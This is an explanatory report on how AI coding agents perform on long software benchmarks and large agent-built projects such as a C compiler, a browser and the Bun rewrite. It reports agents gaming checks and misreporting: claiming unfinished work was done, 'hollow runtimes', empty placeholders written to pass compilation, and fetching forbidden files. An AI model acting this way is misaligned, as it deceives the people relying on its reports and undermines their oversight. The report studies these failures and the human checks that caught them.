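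Tests published between December 2025 and October 2026 partly support the sceptics. Agents complete few of these projects, and they do better when someone gives them more information. But they still fail most tasks even with the extra information, and some of their worst mistakes were violations of written requirements they had been given.

### A document that describes every function

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) leaves the least for the agent to work out. Annotators wrote a detailed document about each of 104 open-source Python libraries. Each document explains the library's purpose, lists its files and the other packages it needs, and describes every class and function with its inputs, outputs and expected behaviour. The agent starts with this document and an empty folder, with no limit on the number of rounds it can work. The researchers then run the library's original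 tests, which the agent hasn't seen, and average the share that pass.

In December 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 40.2%, using Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. No model passed all the tests for more than five of the 104 libraries. Sonnet 4.5 scored 51.8% on libraries of up to 1,500 lines and 25.1% on those of 4,000 or more.

Many agents stopped too early. GPT-5 never declared its work finished on 84.5% of the tasks. It would typically set up the structure, then ask whether to continue and wait. This would be sensible with a person at the keyboard, but here no one replied, which ruined the result. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 had the opposite fault, declaring 49.0% of the tasks finished within 100 rounds. Ding and colleagues suspect that it relied on reasoning to conclude that the code was correct instead of running it. Other agents wrote sound functions but arranged the files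 so that Python couldn't load them.

The researchers also gave Sonnet 4.5 all the tests while it worked. Its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and the number of libraries that passed every test rose from 3 to 18. Access to the tests closed about a third of the gap to a perfect score. The agent could read every test, so not knowing what they would check can't explain the remaining gap.

Scores have since risen a lot. *GLM-5.3*, the Chinese company Z.ai's August 2026 description of its own model, reports 69.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.0% for GLM-5.3. Opus 4.8 therefore did better without the tests than Sonnet 4.5 did with them eight months earlier. The conditions differed, though, because Z.ai added checks for agents that download forbidden files, since an agent could otherwise install the library it is supposed to write. Two of the eight models in the table have no score on this benchmark,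 so the best available model may score higher. The libraries are also public, so agents may have learned in training how some of them behave.

### Whole web products

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 much longer tasks, which include reproducing libraries, copying web applications, machine learning engineering and speeding up algorithms. The median number of steps is 2,347, about 13 times Sonnet 4.5's average on NL2Repo-Bench. The benchmark combines several kinds of check, including an AI judge, because a single set of tests is easier for an agent to exploit. In Z.ai's August table, Opus 4.8 leads with 48.8 and GLM-5.3 scores 42.5, though *GLM-5.3* doesn't explain how the checks are combined into one score. Z.ai also replaced one task's anti-cheating checks because they could reject valid programs and so understate an agent's ability.

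*SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026), the extension to whole products, has more detailed results. It sets agents to copy well-known web products from an empty folder. The 12 tasks are based on products such as Calendly, for booking appointments, and Shopify, for running online shops. The specification describes in detail the requests that other programs can send to the product, and leaves the internal design to the agent. Half the score comes from tests that send such requests directly, and the other half from an AI agent that tries to use the finished product in a browser.

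GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, averaging 74% over three attempts at each product, followed by GPT-5.5 at 73%. Agents usually got the routine parts right, such as logging in. Each specification also includes one deliberately difficult feature central to the product, and agents did much worse on those features.

| Product | Difficult feature | Best group of tests | Worst group of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
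| Google Docs | People's simultaneous edits end in the same text | 84% | 60% |
| Calendly | Free appointments are correct across time zones | 84% | 33% |
| Shopify | Checkout works when buyers compete for an item | 72% | 8% |
| Notion | The program rejects values of the wrong kind | 75% | 2% |
| Zapier | Automated jobs survive failures and don't run twice | 77% | 0% |

These percentages exaggerate the problem for the best models, because they average all eight models tested and the weakest scored only 27% overall. Almost any product would also show a gap between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups of tests.

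In 22 of the 24 Shopify attempts, two buyers who tried to buy the last item at the same moment both received a confirmation. The four leading models made 12 of the 24 attempts, so they must have oversold the item in at least 10. In 16 of the 24 Calendly attempts, two people could book the same appointment, and in 18 the program offered appointments during the hour skipped when the clocks go forward. Chauhan and colleagues counted three kinds of fault. Agents failed 57% of the checks on time calculations, 50% of those on simultaneous or repeated requests, and 37% of those on invalid requests.

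The Calendly task requires a program that prevents double-booking, but the agents had to realise for themselves that two requests might arrive together and that the program must then lock the appointment. An agent won't see the problem if it tests its program by booking one appointment at a time, though a script that sends two requests at once would expose it within seconds.

This fits poorly with Greenblatt's argument about checks that are easy to run. This check was easy to run, but agents either didn't think of it or didn't act on the result. A scaffold like Greenblatt's, which includes instructions to write tests, might have helped, but Chauhan and colleagues used a general-purpose one.

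GPT-5.5's copy of HubSpot, which companies use to keep track of customers, passed about 85% of the direct tests but only about 14% of the checks in the browser. Much of the underlying program worked, but the pages lacked a way to use it.

### A design proposal for a large system

Developers of large open-source systems often begin a major change by writing a proposal. One proposal for Python was to replace the parser in the language's main implementation. It set out a new design, but developers still had to find everything that depended on the old one.

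*LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 proposals of this kind for 29 systems. Each system had at least 50,000 lines of code, and the average was 2.4 million. The proposals averaged 5,000 words, and the developers' changes averaged about 5,500 lines in 65 files. An agent had one attempt, six hours and no internet access. A task counted as resolved if the agent's code passed hidden tests of the new behaviour without breaking existing tests.

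Claude Opus 5 had the best resolution rate, at 14%. With the Claude Code scaffold, it passed 52.7% of the tests of new behaviour but fully implemented only 26.3% of the proposals' testable sections. Time wasn't the main limit, since it used an average of 58 minutes per task. With a simpler scaffold, it took about three times as long and cost $43.60 per task instead of $15.30, but its resolution rate was again 14%.

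Most often, agents changed some of the necessary places in the code and missed others. The proposals mention only 7.3% of the classes (named units of code) that the developers changed, so they give agents little indication of where to look. When the researchers gave three agents a list of the relevant files and a description of the interfaces, the share of tasks each agent resolved rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, to at most 34%.

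Finding the right files probably accounts for much of that gain, but some of it may come from the interface description, which would tell agents the names used in the hidden tests. These tests use the new features through their public interfaces, so if a proposal didn't specify a command's name, an agent could choose another sensible name, write a working feature and still fail. Even with this help, every agent failed at least about two-thirds of the tasks, so writing the change was difficult even when the agent was told where it belonged.

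The agents also broke existing functionality in the systems they were extending. After Opus 5 changed them using Claude Code, the systems failed 27% of the tests they had previously passed. A few build failures could account for much of this, because all of a system's tests fail when it doesn't build.

### A goal without a method

On FrontierSWE, a benchmark from the company Proximal, the agent receives a goal and must work out how to reach it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, the September 2026 version has 34 tasks, including rewriting git in the programming language Zig and decoding speech from recordings of brain activity. Agents have up to 20 hours per task. Each attempt is scored from 0 to 100%, and the leaderboard averages five attempts.

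Prime Intellect's *Launching FrontierSWE on the Environments Hub* reports that when the first version of the benchmark came out, agents ran for an average of 11 hours per task and failed almost all of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 later took first place. The benchmark's makers reported that it worked productively for close to 20 hours on many tasks and completely mastered some. Fable 5 also has the highest score in Z.ai's August table, 88.2. This is a "dominance score", which apparently ranks models against each other, so it doesn't mean that Fable 5 completed 88% of the work.

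FrontierSWE provides better evidence of agents' endurance than of their ability to handle unclear requests. An agent may not know how to reach the goal, but it can usually tell whether it is getting closer. In the task of copying Git, the existing program shows how the copy should behave. In the speech-decoding task, an evaluator can compare the decoded speech with the words the person heard or spoke.

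### One request and two correct programs

Suppose a shop owner asks an agent for a program that removes duplicate customers from a mailing list. The list includes three records with the same postal address.

| Name | Email account | Kept if duplicates share an email account | Kept if duplicates share a name and postal address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz | Family account | Yes | Yes |
| Ana Ruiz | Ana's work account | Yes | No |
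| Ben Ruiz | Family account | No | Yes |

One agent decides that records with the same email account are duplicates, while another decides that records with the same name and postal address are. Each agent tests that its program's result contains no duplicates by its own definition. Both programs pass, but each would fail the other agent's test.

Both interpretations are reasonable. If the owner sends a newsletter by email, the first program stops the family account from receiving two copies. If the owner posts a personal discount card to each customer, the first program sends Ana two cards and Ben none.

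More testing won't show which program the owner wants. The first agent could try its program on a million random lists and never find an error, because every test uses the program's own definition of a duplicate. If the shop had an old program for this job, a single run on these three records would show which one the owner wants. Otherwise the agent has to notice that its definition was a choice and ask something like "If two people share an email account, should both stay on the list?"

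### When only a person knows

*ICAE-Bench* tests whether agents can get missing details from a simulated user. Peng (not the Peng of LoLBench) and colleagues used 480 projects in 12 programming languages and tested six models with two scaffolds. They wrote three incomplete versions of each requirements document. The vaguest is a short request like one a product manager might write, and it omits certain details about the interface, unusual cases and internal structure. The clearest omits only a few details.

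The simulated user answers by matching keywords in the agent's question to its records, so a question on the right subject gets the relevant answer and any other gets a stock reply. The agent can ask only a fixed number of questions. In the mailing list example, asking about shared email accounts would probably get a useful answer, while asking "Is there anything else I should know?" might not.

Agents asked the user for missing details, and the answers helped. But the answers made up only part of the difference between starting with a vague request and starting with the complete document, and agents that obtained more of the details didn't always pass more tests. Peng and colleagues conclude that the larger problem came after the conversation, when agents had to remember what the user had told them and build a coherent program from it. Agents usually reproduced behaviour they had seen in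 examples but had trouble with hidden constraints and boundary cases.

An agent could lose an answer when its context is compacted during a long run, or it might apply the answer in one file while another still relies on the original guess. A late answer can also force large changes, because some missing requirements affect the structure of the whole program. If the shop owner mentions only at the end that one customer may have several email accounts, the agent may have to redesign how it stores customers and change every function that reads those records.

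A real user would be more helpful than this simulated one in some ways. The shop owner might volunteer that many of the customers are couples, or look at an early version and ask where Ben has gone. But real users forget things, contradict themselves and change their minds, whereas the simulated user's answers always agree with the final tests. The results therefore can't show how well the agents would do with a real customer, though they show that access to correct answers isn't enough.

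### Passing the examples and failing the job

A customer may also write down every requirement and provide a couple of examples. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian et al., 2026) studies this case with tasks in which a coding agent has to build or improve another agent. One task calls for an agent that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent gets a written requirement and two example cases, and can submit versions as it works to see how they score on those cases. The researchers then run the final version on six new cases, some of which check for things that the written requirement asks for but the examples don't cover.

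In ten of the benchmark's tasks, the coding agent starts from nothing. In another ten it adds features to an existing agent, and in the last five it tries to raise an existing agent's score on a standard benchmark. The researchers limit the time and the number of submissions. In the October 2026 results, the strongest coding agents averaged 19.1 out of 100 on the first group and 31.6 on the second. On the third, no coding agent closed more than 5% of the remaining gap to a perfect score on average, and 12 of 25 attempts produced no improvement over the starting version.

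Scores were much higher on the example cases than on new ones. In the first group, attempts that finished with at least 90 on the example cases averaged 9.9 on the new ones. This can happen because the examples cover only a small part of the requirement. If a requirement has 20 clauses and the two examples use five of them, an agent can do very well on the examples without building anything for the other 15. The agent was given all 20 clauses, so this failure differs from guessing wrong about an ambiguous request.

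The exact scores warrant caution. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the task materials, which the researchers then checked and refined. It also graded the first group of tasks and was one of the models that attempted them. A model may grade too harshly or favour its own way of working. The third group avoids this problem because the original benchmarks' evaluators produced its scores, which were also poor. GPT-5.6 Sol was also no longer OpenAI's newest model.

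Wang and colleagues tried giving the coding agents more examples, a prescribed design, an instruction to test their work, and more time for each case. These changes shifted the scores but left them low. Greenblatt's remedy also included an instruction to test, which wasn't enough here. But his claim is about tasks that are easy to check reliably, and an agent is harder to check than a file converter because its language model can give different outputs for the same input. A version that succeeds once may fail the next time. The AgentSWE results therefore limit how far his argument extends, but don't contradict it on the tasks he had in mind.

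Wang and colleagues also found "hollow runtimes", code that looks complete but does no work when run. In other cases, coding agents claimed to have finished work that their own records showed was unfinished, and some of the agents that these coding agents built did the same. A customer who can't program may have little evidence that the program works beyond the agent's closing message and a successful demonstration on familiar examples. A much better check would be to try the program on a new case, particularly one that uses a part of the requirement the examples left out.

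## What people contributed to the largest agent-built projects

When a company says autonomous agents built a huge program, outsiders can't easily tell how much direction people gave, because real projects lack the rules that limit human help on benchmarks. Sceptics suspect that people did much of the hardest thinking before the agents started or between runs.

The makers of a C compiler, a web browser and a rewritten JavaScript tool have each described how they worked. Agents wrote nearly all the code, but the accounts support the sceptics' view that people provided the direction. In each project, people chose the goal, supplied a way to check the result, and changed the tests or instructions when agents kept making the same mistake. All three makers work for companies that sell AI models or coding tools, and none says how many hours he spent.

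### A C compiler by 16 agents

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* in February 2026. In it, Carlini, a researcher at the company, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the C language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. Their compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as SQLite and FFmpeg.

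Carlini set the goal of building a compiler that used no outside libraries, was compatible with the established compiler GCC and could compile Linux. He also chose parts of the design, such as how the compiler should represent a program while optimising it, but he didn't explain how to build them. The agents had no internet access.

Each agent worked on its own copy of the code. To claim a task, it added a text file with a name like `parse_if_statement.txt` to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, Git made the second one choose another. When an agent finished its task, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its text file. The scaffold then started a new session with an empty context window. No agent was in charge, and most picked the next obvious problem.

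Sixteen agents can work for at most 5,376 hours in two weeks, so the average session lasted less than three hours. Each new session had to learn about the project from notes in the code folder, so the compiler was built much like the relay of strangers in the argument about many small jobs.

This division of work stopped working when the agents reached the Linux kernel. Until then, each agent could take a different failing test or small program to compile. The kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini solved this with a new test program that compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC, which served as a reference.

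Suppose the agents' compiler compiles 128 of the kernel's files, GCC compiles the rest, and the kernel doesn't run. The fault is almost certainly in the 128 files. An agent can compile half of them with GCC instead and try again, and seven rounds of halving will leave a single file. Because the files were selected at random, different agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

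Carlini says he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He looked for good compiler test suites, watched for the agents' mistakes and wrote new tests to catch them. The agents would spend hours running tests, so he added an option to run a random 1% or 10% of them. He also gave some agents special jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks on every change.

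Even so, he couldn't get several faults fixed:

- An ordinary PC starts Linux in an old 16-bit mode. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes of code for this stage, but Linux allows only 32, so the compiler calls GCC instead.
- The assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still unreliable. Carlini used GCC's versions for his demonstration.
- The programs it compiles run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off.
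- It can't compile every project, so it isn't a drop-in replacement for a real compiler.

Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes often broke something else. He concluded that the compiler had nearly reached the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do. He had built it to test that limit and never presented it as a product.

Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code after it was published. According to a summary by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner was generally impressed but argued that design and stewardship become more important when AI automates the writing of code.

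### A web browser and its borrowed parts

FastRender, a web browser, began in November 2025 as a side project of Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor. In January 2026, Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had worked on the browser for close to a week and written over a million lines of code. His stated goal was to build a browser "from scratch". At the project's peak, about 2,000 agents ran at once.

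Lin had first asked a single agent to plan a browser and kept telling it to continue. It lost track of its work and declared success far too early. He then had agents claim tasks in one shared file, which they had to lock before editing. Agents failed to release the lock or edited the file without locking it, and 20 agents got about as much done as one to three. Carlini's agents created a separate file for each task, so claiming one task didn't block the others.

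In the system Lin settled on, planning agents break a goal into tasks and can hand parts of it to additional planners. Worker agents each complete one task and report back. Agents therefore did most of the dividing, though Lin's team had already split work on the browser into several streams, each with its own instructions and machine.

According to the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), people could stop a run but could not correct the agents during it, and the longest run had lasted about a week. The agents checked their work against the published web standards and reference screenshots of how pages should look, and with the compiler for Rust, the language they were writing in.

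But the project consisted of many runs, and the team rewrote the instructions between them. Lin gives examples in *Towards self-driving codebases*. Early instructions to implement the web standards led agents deep into features that hardly any website uses. The team thought it was obvious that a browser should be reasonably fast, but agents took speed into account only after the instructions mentioned it and the system enforced time limits. Agents also wrote code that used up memory or froze, so the team added tools to contain the damage. Lin's claim that the system needed no intervention is therefore true of the week-long run, but would be misleading if applied to the whole project. He writes that "taste, judgement, and direction came from humans".

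#### The dispute over "from scratch"

Critics soon noticed that FastRender relied on existing components, and some accused the agents of merely gluing together pieces of Servo, an open-source browser engine, and other libraries. The agents had chosen most of the libraries themselves, including Taffy, which handles two of the standard methods for arranging a page, and QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. One agent added QuickJS as a stopgap while others were writing a JavaScript engine for the browser. At the time of Willison's interview, JavaScript didn't work because an agent had switched it off while the engine was unfinished.

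Lin agreed that the agents should have written some of these parts themselves, and said he had never told them which libraries they could not use. Page layout is a large part of a browser engine, so "from scratch" was an overstatement. But it was also an overstatement to say that the agents had merely glued libraries together.

Gregory Terzian, one of Servo's maintainers, accepted that the agents had done more than connect existing libraries and hadn't copied an existing browser, but he called the result a "uniquely bad design" that could never support a real web engine. A bad design can be harder to fix than a missing component because developers may have to replace most of the code.

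Lin concedes something similar about the first simple version, whose architecture turned out to be unsuitable for expanding into a full browser. He blames the initial specification. He may be right, but his explanation also supports much of what the sceptics claim. An experienced engineer asked to build a browser would be expected to choose a structure that could be extended, without being told to. If agents need to be told, then someone who understands browsers has to do part of the design.

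A commenter called polyglotfacto wanted people to be much more involved. They would decide the architecture at every level of detail, and an expert, not an AI judge, would regularly review each area of the code, as maintainers do on open-source projects. This would probably produce a better browser, but the experiment would lose much of the speed that made it interesting.

#### FastRender after the announcement

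When Cursor announced the browser, its automatic tests were failing and it had no build instructions. Both problems were soon fixed, and Willison describes building and running the browser himself in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. In the interview a few days later, Lin showed it loading Wikipedia and CNN, slowly but usably.

For a later run, the team listed the forbidden libraries and had the agents split the code into many separate parts. The code was badly broken at first, but the agents got it working again within a few days. This is good evidence that agents can carry out a major redesign when told to.

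Lin never meant FastRender for everyday use. Its main legacy was the system for coordinating agents, part of which Cursor made available to some users. Willison became less enthusiastic over time. When a commenter, Imustaskforhelp, doubted that a swarm was better than one person with one agent, Willison replied that he was still waiting for concrete evidence that swarms were worthwhile.

### Moving Bun to another language

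Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it mostly in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory explicitly. Mistakes with memory had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler prevents many of these mistakes, but Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner thought rewriting them by hand would take three engineers about a year.

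*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) explains how agents ported Bun to Rust in 11 days that May. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work. The rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

#### Planning and supervision

Before the work began, Sumner decided that the agents would convert the whole program at once, and that the new code would follow the old code as closely as possible so that his team could still understand it. He then spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express typical Zig code in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other agents. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

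He ran about 50 workflows, loops that each gave many agents one kind of task, such as converting files or fixing failed tests. Up to 64 agents worked at a time. One agent wrote each change, and at least two others looked for faults in it. The reviewing agents saw only the change, not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. Another agent then made the corrections. In one case, the reviewers found code that the compiler had accepted but that released memory while another library was still using it.

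Sumner watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the workflow and left the code to the agents. About two minutes into the full conversion, for example, agents began running Git commands that interfered with one another's unfinished work, so he banned those commands in the workflow.

When Sumner asked the agents to make every part of the program compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments to justify this. The placeholders compiled but did nothing. The agents could easily check whether the code compiled, but that didn't show whether it worked, so a person had to notice the problem. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours.

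#### Tests and review

Most of the checking relied on tests that Bun's team already had. The tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so the team could use them unchanged on the new version. On Linux, the suite had about 60,600 tests with 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner merged the new code once it passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests.

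Sumner also compared a lot of the Zig and Rust code side by side, but he can't have read it all. The change added just over a million lines, and reading them in 11 days would have meant about 150 lines a minute for ten hours a day. For most of the code, he relied on the tests and on the agents that reviewed it.

They missed 19 known faults, all of which the team had fixed by July. One came from a check that looks almost the same in both languages. Zig always runs the code inside the check, but Rust removes it from the version that users receive. That code also added a file to a list that Bun needed for reloading pages, so reloading worked during development but sometimes failed for users. Another fault arose because an agent had left in a temporary number, which cut the maximum number of long file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit.

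The Bun rewrite has the best evidence of later success of the three projects. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version since 17 June and has started about 10% faster on Linux with it. Sumner says the new version also fixes 128 bugs in the old one. Willison (2026) examined a copy of Claude Code in July and concluded that the rewritten Bun was running on millions of devices. Bun's own users could then get it only as a preview release.

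The new version also inherited its design from Sumner and his team. Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, has a mixed opinion of that inheritance. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he recalls that Sumner early on took on problems he wasn't yet equipped to solve, and that he learned a great deal but produced mediocre engineering. Whatever the merits of the old design, the agents didn't have to invent a new one, so the port is weaker evidence that agents can design software than that they can translate it accurately.

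### The human contribution that recurs

| | C compiler | FastRender | Bun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the goal | Carlini, with some of the design | Lin, with more detail in later runs | Sumner, who kept the existing design |
| Where the checks came from | Existing test suites, GCC and Carlini's own tests | Web standards, reference screenshots and the Rust compiler | Bun's existing tests and the Zig code |
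| Who divided the work | Agents, until Carlini found a way to split the kernel | Planning agents, within streams set by the team | Sumner's workflows |
| How people corrected it | New tests and stricter automatic checks | New instructions between runs | Changes to the workflows during the run |
| Who reviewed the code | One agent criticised the design | Agents during runs, outside experts afterwards | At least two agents per change, and Sumner for part of it |
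| Later use | Research only | Research only | Claude Code, from June 2026 |

In all three projects, people decided what would count as correct and provided most of the ways to check it. They also noticed when the agents' work did well on the available checks but was bad by any sensible standard, and changed the checks or the instructions. Greenblatt did the same on his two secret projects when he reminded agents of the priorities and told them to clean up their code.

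Correcting the process takes much less time than writing the code, because one new rule applies to every agent. If 64 agents are making the same mistake, one sentence in their instructions can prevent hundreds of bad changes. But someone first has to notice that the mistakes have a common cause. Carlini's agents each kept fixing the same kernel bug, and none of them identified the method as the problem.

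Bun had the most complete checks of the three projects and produced the most usable result. Its agents had 1.4 million checks and the original source code. The compiler's agents had good test suites and GCC, and produced a compiler that worked on many programs but not all. The browser's agents worked from screenshots and written standards, which gave them a less precise target, particularly for the internal design. This fits Greenblatt's view that agents do best when they can check their work. But the three projects can't establish it, because Bun's agents also used a newer model and only Bun was intended for real use.

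The amount of human work the agents saved is also hard to determine. Sumner estimates that they replaced about three years of engineering with 11 days of one engineer's attention, a ratio of roughly 70 to one in working days. This estimate leaves out the years Bun's team spent building the tests and the design. A company without such tests and a design would have to create them first or accept much weaker evidence that the new program works.

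### Review in ordinary work

Each of the three showpiece projects had an expert with a strong interest in the result. At an ordinary software company, the people who direct agents also have to review one another's changes, usually through pull requests, which are proposed changes that a colleague can examine before they are added to the shared code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, agents or other AI tools had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

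| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. AI probably caused much of the increase, but not necessarily all of it. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by a factor of 1.46. Other methods gave estimates from about 1.14 to 1.99, the highest for developers who had started using AI nine months earlier. The true size is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. The company also paid for unlimited use and had many new projects,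 where the gains were largest, so the researchers consider their results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of new features per developer rose along with the total, so the developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

Reviewers couldn't keep up with the increase in pull requests. The company produced 3.1 times as many as before but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved most of the extra ones without comment. Late in the study, the company also began letting AI approve some changes.

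The percentages understate the increase in unreviewed code. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled, so there were about nine times as many unreviewed pull requests in April 2026 as before the target. That is roughly equal to the company's entire output before the target.

This did no obvious immediate harm. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, and soon after an AI-written change they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are crude, because they miss faults nobody has noticed yet and code that has become harder to work with. The AI reviewers may also have caught many problems people used to catch.

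Changes written with AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than changes of similar size that the same developer wrote without AI. They received slightly more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of correction. This suggests the delay came more from reviewers' limited time than from bad code, though the AI-written changes may have been more complex in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

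The same trend is milder in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations and found traceable signs of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, as they had in early 2024. The review rate for those with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed this gap, so a few very active people probably account for it.

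Colleagues reviewed less than 30% of the pull requests from the group that the study calls "fleet operators", the lowest rate of any group. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before these tools were in use, so agents can't account for the whole difference between them and other developers.

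## Whether agent-written code can be extended and maintained

Sceptics argue that a program can pass all its tests and still be a poor basis for further work. Greenblatt, who called the code from his own two projects low quality, partly agrees. The evidence supports the sceptics on code quality. Ag ​ents' code gets more tangled as they extend it and often falls short of what a project's maintainers would accept. There is much less evidence that these problems stop agents from making further changes, at least in programs small enough for an agent to read in full.

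### What tests of behaviour can't detect

Suppose two agents write the `tally` utility, which counts the words in a file. The first agent puts the rule for splitting text into words in one function, which every option uses. The second copies the rule into the code for `-n`, `-i` and `-k`, so it appears in four places. Both programs print the same output for every file, so a test that only runs the programs can't distinguish them.

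The difference matters when a user wants `tally` to count "well-known" as one word. An agent only has to change one function in the first program, but in the second it has to find and change four copies of the rule. If it misses the copy for `-k`, `tally` and `tally -k 1` will give different results for the same file, although `-k 1` shouldn't remove any words. A test of the new feature will catch this only if it uses `-k`.

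Most benchmarks stop before such costs appear, because they score a program once and discard it.

### One program extended five times

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents continue working on their own code. It contains 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a description of new behaviour and the code it wrote earlier, but not the earlier conversation. The descriptions cover only what the program should do, so the agent chooses the internal structure. The agent cannot see any of the tests.

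One problem asks for a tool that searches source code.

| Checkpoint | New requirement | What it demands of the earlier code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find exact text or text patterns in Python files | Nothing, since the agent starts from an empty folder |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too | Changes wherever the program assumed Python |
| 3 | Match the structure of code, so that `print($X)` finds calls to `print` whatever the argument | A way to analyse each language, because comparing text is no longer enough |
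| 4 | Select code by more complex rules and repair it automatically | A way to edit matches without conflicting changes |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java | Three additions if the languages share an interface, or changes throughout if they don't |

By the fifth checkpoint, one agent's program did most of its matching in a single 117-line function. The function had separate branches for each kind of rule inside one loop, so a developer would have to understand most of it before adding another kind.

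Claude Opus 4.7 produced a clearer example on a problem called forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. At the first checkpoint, the program's main function had 38 lines and used a standard Python library to read the user's options. By the eighth, it had 240 lines. The agent had replaced the library with its own code, which had a separate branch for each of the two spellings of seven options, such as `--role admin` and `--role=admin`. The 14 branches were nearly identical, but the agent never moved the shared code into a function.

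### Why agents pass the core tests and fail the strict ones

The benchmark reports three solve rates, each a share of the 196 checkpoints. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* lists these results for GPT-6 Astra, which had the best strict rate on 21 November 2026.

| Rate | What the program must pass | Checkpoints solved |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Tests of behaviour that the description states or shows | 69.4% (136) |
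| Isolated | All tests of the new requirements, including errors and unusual cases | 31.6% (62) |
| Strict | The same tests, plus all those from earlier checkpoints | 16.3% (32) |

Of the 53 points between the core and strict rates, agents lose 38 by mishandling unusual cases of the feature they have just added. Those 38 points are the difference between the core and isolated rates. The other 15 come from failed tests of earlier requirements. Some of those tests fail because a later change broke a feature, and others because the agent never fixed an earlier mistake, which counts against it at every later checkpoint.

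Strict rates would be low even if old code caused no trouble. If an agent had an independent 30% chance of getting each of five checkpoints right and never repaired a mistake, its average strict rate would be about 9%. Astra did better, probably because its successes were concentrated on the easier problems.

Agents also do worse as a problem goes on. In the tests by Orlanski and colleagues, the core rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost per checkpoint rose 2.2-fold. No agent solved a whole problem. Bad structure may be part of the reason, but later requirements may also be harder in themselves. To separate the two causes, someone would have to give agents a well-designed program at a late checkpoint and see whether they did better than with their own code.

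The strict rate has hardly changed in 2026. GPT-5.5 solved 29 checkpoints, only three fewer than Astra, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 28. On ProgramBench, by contrast, the share of almost resolved programs apparently rose about fivefold between GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5. Newer models may be no better at designing programs for later extension. But a ProgramBench agent can run the original program when the documentation is unclear, whereas here an agent can only guess what a hidden test requires. The researchers reviewed every problem and concluded that all were solvable in principle, but some tests may still depend on choices the description leaves open.

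### Measures of tangled and repetitive code

SlopCodeBench also measures the code itself. Its first measure, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function *f* then gets a mass:

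$$\text{mass}(f) = \text{CC}(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)}$$

Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4, and one function of 64 lines with a complexity of 20. The small functions have a mass of 16 each, for a total of 160, and the large one also has a mass of 160. Erosion is therefore 50%, although the large function contains only 29% of the lines. In forge, the main function's complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425.

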